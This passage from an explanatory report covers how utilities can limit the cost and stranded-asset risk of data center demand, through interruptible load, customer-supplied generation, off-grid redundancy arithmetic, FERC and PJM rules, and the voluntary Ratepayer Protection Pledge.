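A utility can avoid building some plants if a data center agrees to cut its use when power is scarce. This also avoids the risk of those plants being stranded.

The best-known estimate of how much this could achieve is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions, which cover about 95 percent of American peak demand. To each region they added a constant new load, and assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed the region's past peak. They then raised the new load until the customers lost a set share of their yearly energy:

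| Share of yearly energy given up | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cuts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

The first figure is close to the 90 GW of data center growth that utilities forecast for 2030. In most of those hours, the customers would have to cut their demand by less than half. They could keep computing on batteries or backup generators.

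The estimate is an upper limit. The researchers did not model transmission lines, and a region may have spare plants but no way to deliver their power to Virginia. Plants that were available at a past peak may since have closed, and owners shut others down for repairs in spring and autumn. The study also spreads the new load across the country, while developers want to build in a few places. Interruptible customers still use fuel and power from the market during the rest of the year, which can raise prices for everyone else.

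Data centers may also be unwilling to cut back, as McKinsey noted, but tests suggest that at least some work can wait. In 2025 the software company Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 chips at a Phoenix data center by 25 percent for three hours while keeping service quality within agreed limits. That August, Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce some machine-learning work when their grids are under strain. The Phoenix test was small, though, and a utility that leaves a plant out of its plans has to be sure the data center will cut back on the day of the decade when the grid is under the most strain. Texas law goes further, requiring large sites that connect after 2025 to install equipment that allows the utility to disconnect them in an emergency.

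An interruptible data center still needs a substation and perhaps a line, so its contract would need the same minimum charges and collateral to cover them.

### Customers who bring their own power

A data center can also pay for new generation by signing a long contract with a merchant generator or putting a plant on its own site. If demand then disappears, the plant's owner and lenders bear the loss unless the utility has guaranteed the plant's costs. In Entergy's arrangement, by contrast, Meta pays toward plants that Entergy will own, and the remaining costs can fall on other customers.

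New power plants take years to build, and a data center that buys a turbine may take a delivery slot that a utility also wants. A data center that opens before its plant draws on the existing supply until the plant is running. A developer can avoid the wait by contracting with a plant that already runs, but other customers then lose that plant's output and may have to pay for a replacement. Texas regulators can therefore put conditions on a large new data center that connects beside an existing power plant.

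Companies that generate power at their data centers usually still want the grid as a backup. The utility saves little if it has to keep enough capacity ready to replace the whole plant when it breaks down. AEP Ohio requires equipment that, if on-site generation fails, instantly cuts the data center's demand by the amount that generation was supplying, so that the site does not exceed its contracted capacity.

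A site with no grid connection removes almost all of the utility's risk, but the developer has to buy its own spare generators. Suppose a data center needs 500 MW from 100 MW turbines, each of which is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With five turbines, at least one would be out nearly a quarter of the time. With six, the site would be short of power for about 290 hours a year, with seven for 33 hours, and with eight for about three. To match a reliable grid, the developer would have to buy eight turbines, or 60 percent more capacity than the data center uses. Customers on a grid share spare plants, so each pays for less spare capacity.

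Local residents also object to noise and air pollution from off-grid plants. Other customers lose what the data center would have paid toward the grid's fixed costs. The data center may still ask for a grid connection later, perhaps when its own plant wears out or becomes too expensive to run.

### Federal rules and voluntary pledges

Federal officials have pressed for large customers to cover their own costs, but most of the terms described here depend on the states. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for customers above 20 MW that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. They would pay for all the grid upgrades their connection requires, and those willing to have their power interrupted would get faster connection studies. By law, FERC must consider and decide on such a proposal, but it does not have to adopt it.

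States have long controlled the terms on which a utility serves its retail customers, and many objected to a federal rule for connecting those customers. Even if FERC has the authority to issue such a rule, it would not by itself set the length of a retail contract or a minimum payment for a utility's power plants. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large customers, partly because it intruded on the states' authority.

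FERC's orders to a grid operator have legal force. In December 2025 the agency ordered the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for data centers beside power plants. PJM had to offer them several kinds of transmission service, including one that PJM can interrupt and one that limits how much power the site may draw from the grid. A data center that accepts less service can pay for less of the grid, so other customers are protected only if it stays within the limit.

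The companies' own promises are broader but weaker. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers, to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and to pay whether or not they use the power. The pledge is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it. It does not bind the developers and neoclouds that did not sign, which are the customers most likely to run out of money.

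A commission can make the same promises enforceable by putting them in a tariff or approving a contract that contains them. S&P Global reported in 2026 that most states, including those Entergy serves, still lacked effective safeguards to make developers pay the costs of serving new data centers.
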